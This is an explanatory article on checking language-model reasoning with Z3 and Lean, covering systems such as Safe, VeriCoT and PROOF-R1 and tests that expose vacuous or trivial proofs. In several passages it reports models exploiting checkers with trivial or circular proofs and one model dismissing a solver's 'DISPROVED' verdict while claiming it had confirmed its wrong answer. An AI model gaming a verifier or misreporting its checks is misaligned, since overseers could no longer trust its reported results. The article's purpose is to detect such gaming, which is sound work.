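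In the scheduling study, by contrast, Amonkar and colleagues found that reasoning models generally used fewer tokens to write a program for the solver than to work out the solution themselves, except for Qwen3 on grid puzzles. In most combinations of model and task, however, they were less accurate with the solver. It therefore remains unclear whether a strong reasoning model does better with a solver than when it uses the same number of tokens to reason without one. The best evidence that a solver improves accuracy for the same number of tokens comes from a model that few people would now choose for logic puzzles.

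Training a model to use a solver may make its answers more accurate. Ganguly and colleagues trained their Sequent-Prover models on successful sessions with Z3 and tested them on 7,254 problems from 37 collections. The smallest model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt rose only from 99.1% to 99.5%. Both models used Z3 before and after training, so the results show that a small model can learn to formalize much more reliably, but not how either model would do if it answered directly.

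A check that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be useful if it picks out the answers that need a second look. Suppose the model in the invented example gets 95 of 100 questions right, and the check still passes six in seven right answers and one in five wrong ones. About 81 right answers and one wrong one pass, for a precision of nearly 99%. The system declines about 18 questions, including about 14 that the model had answered correctly. A person who rereads those 18 answers would find four of the model's five mistakes, which is worth the effort for medical or legal questions but perhaps not for trivia. Kimi-K2.5 got little of this benefit on AR-LSAT. The system declined only about two of the 230 questions, and precision on the rest was 96.3%, barely above the 95.7% the model reached without a solver.

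## Can each step of a model's reasoning be checked?

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the model must decide whether he qualifies in 2023. It might write that Charlie is at most 15 that year, which is wrong because he is 17 or 18. He is under 21 either way, so the model would still correctly answer yes, and a check of only the final answer would miss the mistake. The mistake would matter if the next question were whether Charlie is old enough to drive.

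A right answer can also come from two mistakes that cancel out, or from a lucky guess presented with an argument. Anyone who relies on the argument as well as the answer, such as a lawyer, needs the steps to be right.

### From one step to a verdict

To check a step, a system first separates it from the rest of the text. It then collects the premises the step relies on, which may be facts in the question, earlier steps or common knowledge, and translates the premises and the step into a formal language. It can then run the two queries described earlier, with the step as the claim. The step may follow from the premises, contradict them or remain undecided.

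From Charlie's year of birth alone, Z3 can neither prove nor refute the correct version of the step, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", because no formula connects a year of birth with an age. If the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, Z3 can prove the step. "Charlie is at most 15" remains undecided, because the premise sets only an upper limit, and an age of 14 satisfies both statements. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction here, but it would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age to refute the step.

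A step can pass the check even if one of its premises is wrong. For example, if a model wrongly writes that Charlie was born in 2008, the step "Charlie is at most 15 in 2023" passes because it follows from that year. The system has to catch the wrong year separately, by comparing it with the question.

### Safe: a Lean theorem for each step

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check solutions to mathematics problems in this way. A language model splits a solution into steps, and GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each one, taking its assumptions from the question and the earlier steps. One problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. A step in the solution replaces the product with 4 × 6 × 1. In slightly simpler notation than the original, the theorem for that step is:

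```lean
theorem step (n : ℤ) (h : n % 7 = 2) :
    ((n + 2) * (n + 4) * (n + 6)) % 7 = (4 * 6 * 1) % 7 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts to replace the placeholder with a proof that Lean accepts. Each step ends in one of four states:

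- The step needs no check, for instance because it only repeats the question.
- GPT-4o could not produce a usable Lean statement.
- The prover proved the statement.
- The prover found no proof of the statement.

Safe doesn't try to prove the opposite of a step, so none of these states means the step is wrong. A missing proof could be due to a mistake in the step, a mistake in the translation, or a prover too weak to find the proof.

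For this reason, Liu and colleagues score the whole solution rather than reject it over one unproved step. A very small neural network takes the sequence of step states as input, without the text or the proofs, and returns a score between 0 and 1. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems, labeled by whether the final answer was right, were enough to train it.

Safe then combines this score, r, with a score, p, from a process reward model. This is a language model trained to predict from the text of the steps whether a solution will end in the right answer. The combined score is r^α × p^(1−α), where α sets the weight of each part. A value of r or p near zero lowers the combined score. Safe picks the solution with the highest combined score from five solutions to the same problem.

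The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly on MATH-500, a set of 500 high school competition problems. "Two reward models" is the best pair that Liu and colleagues tried without formal checking. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the five solutions was right.

| Model | One solution | Step states only | Best single reward model | Two reward models | Safe | Any of five |
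|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

The states alone are enough to choose better solutions, even though they contain little information. But Safe's lead over two ordinary reward models combined is under one point for three of the four models, so much of its advantage over a single reward model may come from combining two scores. Liu and colleagues also estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model, and its prover made about seven attempts per step on average.

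They also counted the states of 43,652 steps in solutions by Llama 3.1. The last column is the share of those steps that came from solutions with a correct final answer.

| State | Steps | From right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No check needed | 10,049 | 44% |
| No usable Lean statement | 2,794 | 49% |
| Proved | 25,017 | 57% |
| Not proved | 5,792 | 40% |
| All steps | 43,652 | 51% |

A proof of one step is therefore weak evidence that the final answer is correct. Half of the steps in wrong solutions had proofs, as expected, since a single mistake can make a solution wrong even when its other steps are correct.

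Translating the steps into Lean also introduces errors. GPT-4o-mini compared all 30,809 Lean statements with the steps they came from and rated 18.6% of them a poor match. That figure is a language model's judgment, but the paper includes examples of such mismatches. In one problem, the unknown N is the last digit of the six-digit number 21420N. The Lean theorem uses 21420 + N instead, and the proof passes only because both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3. In a worked example from Safe's prompt, the English step sets x to 2 and correctly finds a = −3, but the Lean statement sets x to 3. This makes the statement false, so a correct step would be marked "not proved".

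### VeriCoT: finding the missing premises

VeriCoT, a system by Feng and colleagues, has to look for premises as well as check steps, because arguments about tax law or medicine rely on a document and on unstated facts, whereas mathematical solutions usually include the premises they use.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into a formula for Z3, reusing names from earlier steps where it can. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the statements already established, and then whether it follows from them. If it does neither, the model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common knowledge. The system translates these too, drops any that conflict with the established statements, and tests whether the step follows from the rest. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if no suitable premises support it ("ungrounded") or if the model can't translate it. The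 chain of steps passes only if every step does.

Charlie's case needs all three sources. His year of birth comes from the question, the link between year of birth and age is common knowledge, and the age limit of 21 comes from the document. The model's third step says that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. The document never mentions 18, but the step follows from the document's limit of 21, which also covers anyone 18 or younger.

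The first step repeats Charlie's year of birth and living arrangements, and VeriCoT proposes a premise identical to it. Z3 then proves that the statement follows from itself. This is harmless here because the question does contain those facts, but all the support for the step comes from comparing the premise with the question, which Z3 can't do.

VeriCoT can use a second language model as a judge to make that comparison. The judge checks whether a document supports the premises drawn from it, and whether premises from common knowledge are acceptable in context. On SARA, a set of US tax law questions, the judge accepted 93.5% of the premises from documents and 83.9% of those from common knowledge. The judge would probably reject "the sky is purple", but it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the premise.

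The other two tests were ProofWriter and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source. In the table, coverage and precision refer to the chains that pass. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of failing chains that have the right answer.

| Test | Coverage | Precision | Right answers among failures | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
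| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

The method is usable only because it looks for premises. Without this search, coverage was 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A pass is a good reason to trust the answer on ProofWriter, but little reason to on BioASQ, where an answer whose chain fails is almost as likely to be right.

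The precision figures here are for final answers, although the method is meant to find bad steps. Nobody labeled the steps by hand as right or wrong for this table, so it can't show how many bad steps pass the check or how many good ones fail it.

Feng and colleagues also gave the model the list of errors and asked it to revise. Coverage rose by 8 to 15 points, depending on the test, but accuracy barely changed, rising from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA and falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter. Some of the revised arguments that passed may be better arguments for answers that were already right, but these figures can't show whether the reasoning improved or the text just became easier to formalize.

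### Are 39% of the steps behind right answers wrong?

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) formally checked the steps that language models wrote. They report that the checks disproved 39.3% of steps in reasoning chains with a right answer and 52.4% in chains with a wrong one. They conclude that models often reach right answers without sound logic.

That conclusion requires most of the disproofs to be correct, and the paper doesn't report how many were. Its text also doesn't specify the models, the questions or the number of steps behind the two percentages. A disproof can result from a wrong step or from a correct step that was translated badly, and the only way to tell which is to compare the English with the formula.

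Cao and colleagues acknowledge that text that is ambiguous or depends on common sense can be translated into wrong formulas, which then produce wrong feedback. To prepare training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write formal checks for solutions with correct answers and predict what each check would print. About 40% of the 9,162 solutions had at least one check whose output differed from the prediction. The researchers repaired some and discarded 1,400, or 15% of the total. These mismatches show that the model often misjudged its own formal code, though they don't prove that its translations were wrong.

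One of their printed examples is about the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. The model answered 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a program to confirm it. The program tested whether 3 × 27³ is the cube of a multiple of 3, an equation with no bearing on whether 81 is a cube. It printed "DISPROVED". The model's answer really was wrong, but the check would have given no valid reason to reject it. (The model dismissed the result anyway, and wrote that a closer look had confirmed 81.)

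The word "disproved" is also unreliable. In the cube example, the program prints "PROVED" if Z3 returns `sat`. In another example, about demand curves, the program asserts the negation of the claim, so `unsat` counts as a proof and `sat` as a counterexample. With the second method, a step that only lacks a premise would produce a counterexample. If the study counted such steps as disproved, the 39.3% would include true steps that leave a premise unstated, as most human arguments do. The paper doesn't describe how it separated these steps from false ones.

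Safe's counts suggest a figure lower than 39.3%, at least for mathematics. In solutions with a right answer, the prover failed on 14% of the steps that had a Lean statement, compared with 24% in solutions with a wrong answer. The 14% includes correct steps that were mistranslated or too hard to prove, though faulty translations could also have let some bad steps pass. The two studies used different methods and probably different problems, so Safe's counts don't refute the 39.3%, but they make it hard to accept as a general rate of bad reasoning.

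The 13-point gap between right and wrong chains is some evidence that the checks detect real mistakes. But harder questions could also explain the gap, by producing both more wrong answers and more faulty translations. To settle this, the researchers would need to have people compare each formula with its sentence in a random sample of disproved steps.

### Training with the checker

A checker can also help train a model, either by selecting examples for it to imitate or by supplying a reward. Models sometimes learn to exploit a checker, so training could favor trivial proofs, which pass the checker but don't support the answer.

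Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT to select training examples for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on about 1,200 of Claude's chains that had passed both Z3 and the judge. Its accuracy on ProofWriter was 51.1%, compared with 47.3% when trained on randomly chosen chains. On BioASQ the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. The judge is the main protection against trivial proofs, since Z3 would accept a step if an invented premise simply restated it.

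As described earlier, Ganguly and colleagues also selected examples, training Sequent-Prover on successful Z3 sessions. This helped the smallest model far more than the 27-billion-parameter one. Their test for contradictory premises offers some protection against trivial proofs, but it would not catch a premise that restates the conclusion, because such a premise can be consistent with the others.

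Cao and colleagues train Qwen2.5 models in two stages. First, the models learn to imitate about 14,000 solutions in which short programs and their output appear between the steps of the argument. Then the models attempt harder problems several times each, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is about 4 points for a right answer in the proper format and −2 for a wrong one, with deductions for excess length, stray formatting and more than three program runs. Badly malformed responses lose more.

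Z3's verdict does not count toward this reward. The abstract describes a method that penalizes errors in intermediate steps, but a solution with a correct final answer would still get the full reward even if Z3 returned "disproved" for every step. The verdict matters only because the model reads it and may change its reasoning in response.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 51.9% over six tests of logic, mathematics and science. A version trained on the same problems without programs scored 37.0%, but this is a weak baseline, because Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 43.7%. SimpleTIR, a competing model that also runs programs, scored 49.4%. Most of the improvement came by the end of the imitation stage, when the model scored 49.8%. The programs also do ordinary arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of calculation from the benefit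 of checking logic.

Claude wrote the programs for the imitation stage under an instruction meant to prevent trivial checks. The instruction forbids circular uses of Z3, such as entering −6 as a value and then confirming that it equals −6. The reward does not detect such a check if the model writes one later.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, do reward the steps themselves. Their system, PROOF-R1, requires the model to write each step as a formal conclusion, together with the statements it relies on and the rule of logic it uses. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows from those statements alone. If it does, later steps may cite it, and if it doesn't, the system rejects any step that tries to. Each step receives one of four scores:

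| Score | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | The step is malformed |
| 0.1 | It is well formed, but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| 0.3 | The conclusion follows, but the step misapplies its rule or makes no real progress |
| 1.0 | The step passes every test |

The 0.3 score is the main guard against trivial steps such as "Ana is a contractor, therefore Ana is a contractor", which are valid but do not advance the proof. Training compares each score with the recent average for steps that use the same rule, so a score of 0.3 counts against the model when that average is above 0.3.

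A separate reward for the right final answer goes only to steps that the answer depends on, so valid but irrelevant steps don't receive it. The system finds the relevant steps by working backward from the conclusion through the statements that each step cites.

On ProverQA, a collection of logic problems, PROOF-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy 3.2 points above the best of the competing methods, which included training on the final answer alone. The share of steps that correctly applied their stated rule rose by 10.8 points. On the hardest problems, accuracy was 44.9% with the full method, 41.4% when every step shared the answer reward and 37.9% without the step scores, so both parts seem to help.

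The newer Qwen3-8B already answered nearly all the problems correctly. The benefit for that model was mostly in the proofs, where 94.4% of steps correctly applied their stated rule, compared with 89.3% for the best alternative. Two methods that need no training had slightly higher accuracy, but they call the model several times per question.

Z3 itself seems reliable. Zhang and colleagues rechecked more than 31,000 steps from the Qwen2.5-7B experiments with other tools. A second solver, cvc5, agreed with Z3 whenever both returned a result. Isabelle proofs, built independently of any such solver, confirmed all 18,734 steps that Z3 had accepted.

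A checked proof is guaranteed to support its answer only if the premises are consistent and the formulas mean what the English means. These tools didn't test either condition in the comparison. PROOF-R1 avoids many translation errors because its training problems, unlike questions from ordinary users, come with the premises already written in formal logic.

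## How can a valid proof establish nothing?

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether its lending policy guarantees that no approved loan exceeds the applicant's limit. The two relevant rules are that the bank approves a loan only after a review, and that no loan of more than $50,000 passes a review. The correct answer is no, because an applicant with a limit of $5,000 could ask for $9,000, pass the review and get the loan without anyone breaking either rule.

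No valid proof of the claim from those two rules exists. A model that answers yes can still produce a file that Lean accepts, by changing the statement, the premises or the meaning of a word. The examples below all start with the same line of Lean, which introduces loans, two properties a loan may have, and two amounts in whole dollars:

```lean
variable (Loan : Type) (Approved Reviewed : Loan → Prop) (amount limit : Loan → Nat)
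```

In this notation the claim is `∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x`. It means that for every loan x, if the bank approved x, then the amount of x is at most the applicant's limit.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A tautological statement is true whatever the facts are. This one resembles the claim:

```lean
theorem tautological :
    ∀ x, Approved x → (amount x ≤ limit x ∨ limit x < amount x) := by
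  intro x _
  omega
```

The symbol `∨` means "or", and `omega` is a Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The theorem is that every approved loan is either within the limit or over it. Lean correctly accepts it because any number is either at most another number or greater than it. The theorem would still be true if the bank lent everyone ten times their limit. A cruder tautology, such as "True if and only if True", is easier to spot because it doesn't mention loans.

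A tautology can also hide in a definition:

```lean
def WithinLimit (a l : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem always_true : ∀ x, Approved x → WithinLimit (amount x) (limit x) :=
  fun _ _ => trivial
```

The theorem looks exactly like the claim to anyone who doesn't read the line above it. But the definition ignores both numbers and makes `WithinLimit` true of any pair, including $9,000 and $5,000. Lean verified that every approved loan has a property that everything has. (`trivial` is Lean's own name for the proof of `True`.)

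The third way to change the statement is to prove something weaker:

```lean
theorem weaker
    (h1 : ∀ x, Approved x → Reviewed x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Reviewed x → amount x ≤ 50000) :
    ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ 50000 :=
  fun x hx => h2 x (h1 x hx)
```

Both premises are in the policy, and the proof depends on both. Lean verified that no approved loan exceeds $50,000. That is true and may be useful, but it doesn't answer the question about each applicant's own limit.

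The same thing happens with code. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result is not negative. The verifier therefore accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

### Premises that do too much

An assumed conclusion gives the shortest proof of all:

```lean
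theorem assumed (h : ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x) :
    ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x :=
  h
```

Lean verified that the claim follows from itself, which is true of every claim. The premise `h` is not in the bank's policy, but Lean could not check this because it has no access to the policy.

In longer files, the assumption can be harder to see. Lean lets users bundle objects and assumptions into a structure, so a theorem might begin with a single harmless-looking premise such as `(p : LendingPolicy)` while a field of `LendingPolicy` states the claim. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes a project to formalize a theorem in geometry, lists such structures among the parts that needed the most careful review, because a field could accidentally restate the desired conclusion.

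A careless translation can have the same effect without adding a premise. In one of the problems Kim and colleagues studied, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion from the premise requires a rule that links a place to the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, so the conclusion followed without that rule.

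Contradictory premises prove every claim. Suppose the model adds two premises from elsewhere in the bank's documents: every loan is for at least $1,000, and loan `a`, made to an employee, was for $800.

```lean
theorem contradictory (a : Loan)
    (h1 : ∀ x, 1000 ≤ amount x)
    (h2 : amount a = 800) :
    ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x := by
  have h3 := h1 a    -- loan a is for at least 1000
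  exfalso            -- derive a contradiction instead of the claim
  omega              -- 800 is not at least 1000
```

The proof never mentions approval or limits. It works because of a principle that logicians call explosion: from a contradiction, anything follows. If P is any statement that the premises both imply and deny, and Q is any claim at all, the derivation takes two lines:

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
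2. P is false, so the true part of "P or Q" must be Q.

Lean is right to accept the theorem. A proof shows that the conclusion holds in every scenario where the premises hold, and here no scenario satisfies the premises, so there is none in which the conclusion could fail. But the proof is useless, because the same three lines also prove that every approved loan is over the limit.

### Claims about nothing

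Premises can be consistent with each other and still rule out every case that the claim is about. Suppose the policy requires a credit score of at least 700 for approval, on a scale that ends at 850, and the model writes 900 by mistake:

```lean
theorem never_holds (score : Loan → Nat)
    (h1 : ∀ x, score x ≤ 850)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Approved x → 900 ≤ score x) :
    ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x := by
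  intro x hx
  have h3 := h1 x       -- the score is at most 850
  have h4 := h2 x hx    -- the score is at least 900
  omega
```

These premises don't contradict each other, since a bank that refuses every loan satisfies both. Lean verified that the claim has no exceptions under these premises. An exception would have to be an approved loan, and no loan can reach the score of 900 needed for approval.

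An empty set has the same effect, and a small programming error is enough to produce one. This Z3 program reads the bank's records and looks for an approved loan over the limit:

```python
from z3 import *

loans    = [("approved", 9000, 5000), ("refused", 700, 400)]  # status, amount, limit
approved = [x for x in loans if x[0] == "Approved"]           # capital A: finds nothing

s = Solver()
s.add(Or([BoolVal(amount > limit) for _, amount, limit in approved]))
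print(s.check())                                              # prints: unsat
```

The records use a small "a", so the list of approved loans is empty. The program then has Z3 check whether at least one item on the list is over the limit. An "or" with no alternatives is false, so Z3 correctly returns `unsat`, and the program's author concludes that no approved loan exceeds the limit, even though the first loan in the records is approved and exceeds it by $4,000.

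The proofs based on contradictory premises, on a condition that never holds and on an empty set are all vacuous proofs.

### Vacuity in model checking

Engineers who use model checkers have dealt with vacuous results for more than twenty years. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described the problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. The standard example, which also appears in Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant". It holds in a system that never receives a request, because no request goes without a grant. The user may then think the system handles requests well, when the description leaves out the step in which a request arrives.

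Engineers write the property as AG(req → AF grant). AG means "at every point of every run", and AF means "sooner or later, on every run from here". Kupferman and Vardi's general definition is that a property passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. To test the part about grants, replace it with something impossible:

AG(req → AF false)

The new property requires every request to eventually lead to something that never happens, so a system can satisfy it only if it never receives a request. If the new property passes too, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker can produce a run that contains a request, and since the original property passed, that request eventually gets its grant. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. It gives the user a positive example, which an ordinary pass does not.

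Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the idea more generally as a search for passing properties that would still pass if they were stronger. "Every request leads to the impossible" is a severe test because it is a very strong property.

Replacing one part at a time doesn't always show what matters in a property. The earlier tautology was that every approved loan is within the limit or over it. If a bank has approved loans of both kinds, replacing either part with false makes the property fail, because the other part doesn't cover every loan. So both parts seem to matter. But the limit itself doesn't, because replacing it with any other number in both places wouldn't change the result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that Beer and colleagues' definition suits a part that occurs only once, and later definitions deal with repeated parts.

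The tautology also passes in every system, so the fault is in the property, not the description of the system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it isn't clear how to define vacuity when there is no system to check a formula against. Logic questions have no system either, but their premises serve a similar purpose by determining which scenarios are possible.

Vacuity checks became a standard extra step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops*. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) notes that a model checker can also pass a TLA+ specification that asserts nothing.

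Not every vacuous pass is a mistake. An engineer who describes only the normal operation of a pump, for example, would expect "if the pump fails, the backup starts" to pass vacuously. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report that users don't consider every vacuity found in real projects a problem, and that they may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman therefore look for a way to rank the warnings by importance. A language model's answer can also be vacuous but correct. If a branch approved no loans in May, "no" is the right answer to "did this branch lend anyone too much in May?", although the reader would probably want to know why.

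### Tests that expose a trivial proof

Five tests are in common use or easy to set up. The table shows how each one does on the loan examples.

| Kind of trivial proof | Are the premises satisfiable? | Is the negation provable too? | Which premises does it need? | Does it survive a false conclusion? | Does it get known cases right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tautological statement | misses | misses | exposes | misses | exposes |
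| Term that is always true | misses | misses | exposes | misses | exposes |
| Weaker claim | misses | misses | misses | misses | exposes |
| Assumed conclusion | misses | misses | gives a hint | misses | exposes, through the premises |
| Contradictory premises | exposes | exposes | exposes | exposes | exposes, through the premises |
| Condition that never holds | misses | misses | exposes | exposes | exposes, through the premises |
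| Empty set | misses | misses | exposes | exposes | exposes |

Z3 can check whether the premises are satisfiable if it is given them without the claim. For the $1,000 minimum and the $800 loan, it returns `unsat`, so the premises contradict each other. The equivalent check in Lean is to replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and try to prove it. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes using this check, called "hypothesis rejection", to clean a large set of formal statements that a model had written for training. One of those statements assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. The first equation implies that z⁶ = (−1)³ = −1, which contradicts the third. When the prover proved `False` from a statement's premises, the researchers discarded the statement. A failed attempt to prove `False` doesn't show that the premises are consistent.

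If Z3 returns `sat`, the scenario it found is worth reading. Under the credit score premises, the bank has approved no loans in any scenario. If we add a constraint that at least one approved loan exists and run the query again, Z3 returns `unsat`, which shows that the premises rule out every approved loan.

The plain satisfiability test can pass because of a case that nobody had in mind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists a Lean statement about a sequence of numbers that must be strictly increasing and whose last term must equal its first. The paper classifies these premises as contradictory, and for any sequence of two or more terms they are. But the Lean statement also allows a sequence with one term, which satisfies both premises because its first term is its last, so the test would pass.

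**Is the negation provable too?** Before a proof exists, it is useful to try proving the negation of the whole theorem, including its premises. *h1* (2026), which describes an automated prover, instructs its model to put every parameter and hypothesis of the original theorem inside the negation, giving the form `¬ (∀ x, premises → conclusion)`. If the premises stayed outside, contradictory premises would "disprove" a theorem as easily as they prove it. For the bank's actual policy, the $9,000 loan to the applicant with a $5,000 limit is enough to prove the negation.

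Looking for a disproof early can save a lot of work. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the integral of a function that both rises and falls. The agent kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

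Once Lean has accepted a theorem, the negation of the whole theorem can't be proved unless Lean's own logic is inconsistent. The next check therefore has to keep the premises and negate only the claim. If both the claim and its negation follow from the premises, the premises contradict each other, as in the last row of the four Z3 outcomes described earlier.

Trying to prove a claim's negation does not reveal that the claim's condition never holds. If a bank has no approved loans, the claim "every approved loan is within the limit" passes, and no one can prove its negation, "some approved loan exceeds the limit". But the opposite claim, "every approved loan exceeds the limit", passes with the same proof as the original. If both claims pass, there are no approved loans. The same check detects a claim about an empty set.

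**Which premises does it need?** If a proof survives after someone removes all the premises, its statement is true regardless of the policy. The tautology and the always-true definition both fail this test. Z3 can automate the search with what it calls an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that can't all hold together. The user gives each constraint a name, and after `unsat` Z3 lists the names in the core. Here is the credit score example, for one arbitrary loan:

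```python
from z3 import *

approved = Bool("approved")
amount, limit, score = Ints("amount limit score")

s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(score <= 850, "scale")
s.assert_and_track(Implies(approved, score >= 900), "rule")
s.assert_and_track(approved, "is_approved")       # the claim, denied: the loan is approved ...
s.assert_and_track(amount > limit, "over_limit")  # ... and it is over the limit
print(s.check())                                  # prints: unsat
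print(s.unsat_core())                             # lists scale, rule, is_approved
```

The core leaves out `over_limit`, so the result doesn't depend on amounts or limits. We can see this only because the program states the denial of the claim as two separate constraints. If the denial were a single constraint, "the loan is approved and over the limit", it would appear in the core and the result would look normal. If the premises contradict each other, the core contains only premises.

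When a premise assumes the conclusion, the core contains only that premise and the negated claim. Such a core is a reason to read the premise, but some legitimate proofs also need only one premise. Any constraint left out of the core is unnecessary, but Z3 doesn't guarantee the smallest core by default, so some constraints in it may be unnecessary too.

**Does the proof still pass with a false conclusion?** *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) automates this test in Lean. Its program replaces the conclusion with `VacQ`, a meaningless statement that Lean has no information about, and reruns the old proof. If the proof still passes, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. The contradictory loan theorem passes this way, while a proof from consistent premises would fail.

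The check came out of a failure that occurred while Mei and Douglas were formalizing a reference work on mathematical functions. A language model compared the Lean statement of an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals with the source and judged it faithful. Only a review of the proof showed that two premises, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, couldn't both be true.

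The result also depends on how much of the conclusion is replaced. The proof for the credit score example starts by taking an arbitrary approved loan, so it fails if `VacQ` replaces the whole claim. It still works if `VacQ` replaces only `amount x ≤ limit x`, as in the table. This narrower replacement is the same test that model checkers run when they replace "grant" with "false". A proof can pass this test even when the premises contradict each other, as long as it doesn't depend on the contradiction, so it's worth running the satisfiability test as well.

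**Does it get known cases right?** The last test needs a few small scenarios in which a person already knows the answer.

| Scenario | Does the bank follow its policy? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| A: approved loan of $400, limit $500 | yes | yes |
| B: approved loan of $9,000, limit $5,000 | yes | no |
| C: approved loan of $60,000, limit $5,000 | no | no |

The test is to evaluate the formal conclusion in each scenario. The tautology and the always-true version of `WithinLimit` are true in B, where the original claim is false. The weaker claim is also true in B, since $9,000 is less than $50,000. But it is correctly false in C, so someone who tried only A and C would have missed the problem. The scenarios have to include one where the original claim is barely false.

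The premises also need to be checked against scenarios. In scenario B, the bank follows its policy, so any faithful version of the policy must be true there. The assumed conclusion is false in B, so it is stronger than the policy. No scenario satisfies the contradictory premises. The rule about a score of 900 is false for any approved loan with a real credit score.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of programming tasks in Lean with tests of this kind. One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. Removing the item at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has three parts: the result is one item shorter, the items before the position are unchanged, and the later items have moved up by one place. The tests include three wrong results, each of which violates a different part. [1, 2, 4] is too short,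 [2, 2, 4, 5] has a wrong first item, and [1, 2, 4, 4] has a wrong last item. If a model leaves out one part of the specification, the specification will accept one of these wrong results, which shows that it is incomplete. Half the tasks have 12 or more such negative tests.

Vempaty and colleagues compare this with a faster check on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The faster check looks for any term from the separate specification in the condition that the verifier proved. It takes less than a hundredth of a second and catches programs with no condition. But it also rejects good conditions that are written out in full, and it accepts a term that is always true. The program that returns 0 as the largest number passes too, because its condition contains a term from the specification. A negative test would catch that program, for example by checking whether the specification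 allows 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7.

Checking a formalization against known cases can reveal errors but can't prove that it is right. The Hamilton project tried to overcome the limits of hand-picked cases by having a separate AI agent, a "refuter", assume that each new statement was false, vacuous or about the wrong thing. The refuter looked for extreme cases, such as a zero value that the statement should have excluded, and where possible wrote its counterexample in Lean. Another agent reran the counterexample before anyone changed the statement.

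*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes another check, for cases where a person or an earlier program has already settled the formal statement. It compares the structure of the finished file with that of the original statement, to catch a model that changes the conditions or adds axioms while proving. This finds an assumed conclusion that the model added during the proof, but not one that was already in the original statement.

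### A short proof can be a good one

Suppose the bank changes its second rule, so that a loan passes the review only if it is within the applicant's limit. Now the claim does follow from the policy:

```lean
theorem honest
    (h1 : ∀ x, Approved x → Reviewed x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Reviewed x → amount x ≤ limit x) :
    ∀ x, Approved x → amount x ≤ limit x :=
  fun x hx => h2 x (h1 x hx)
```

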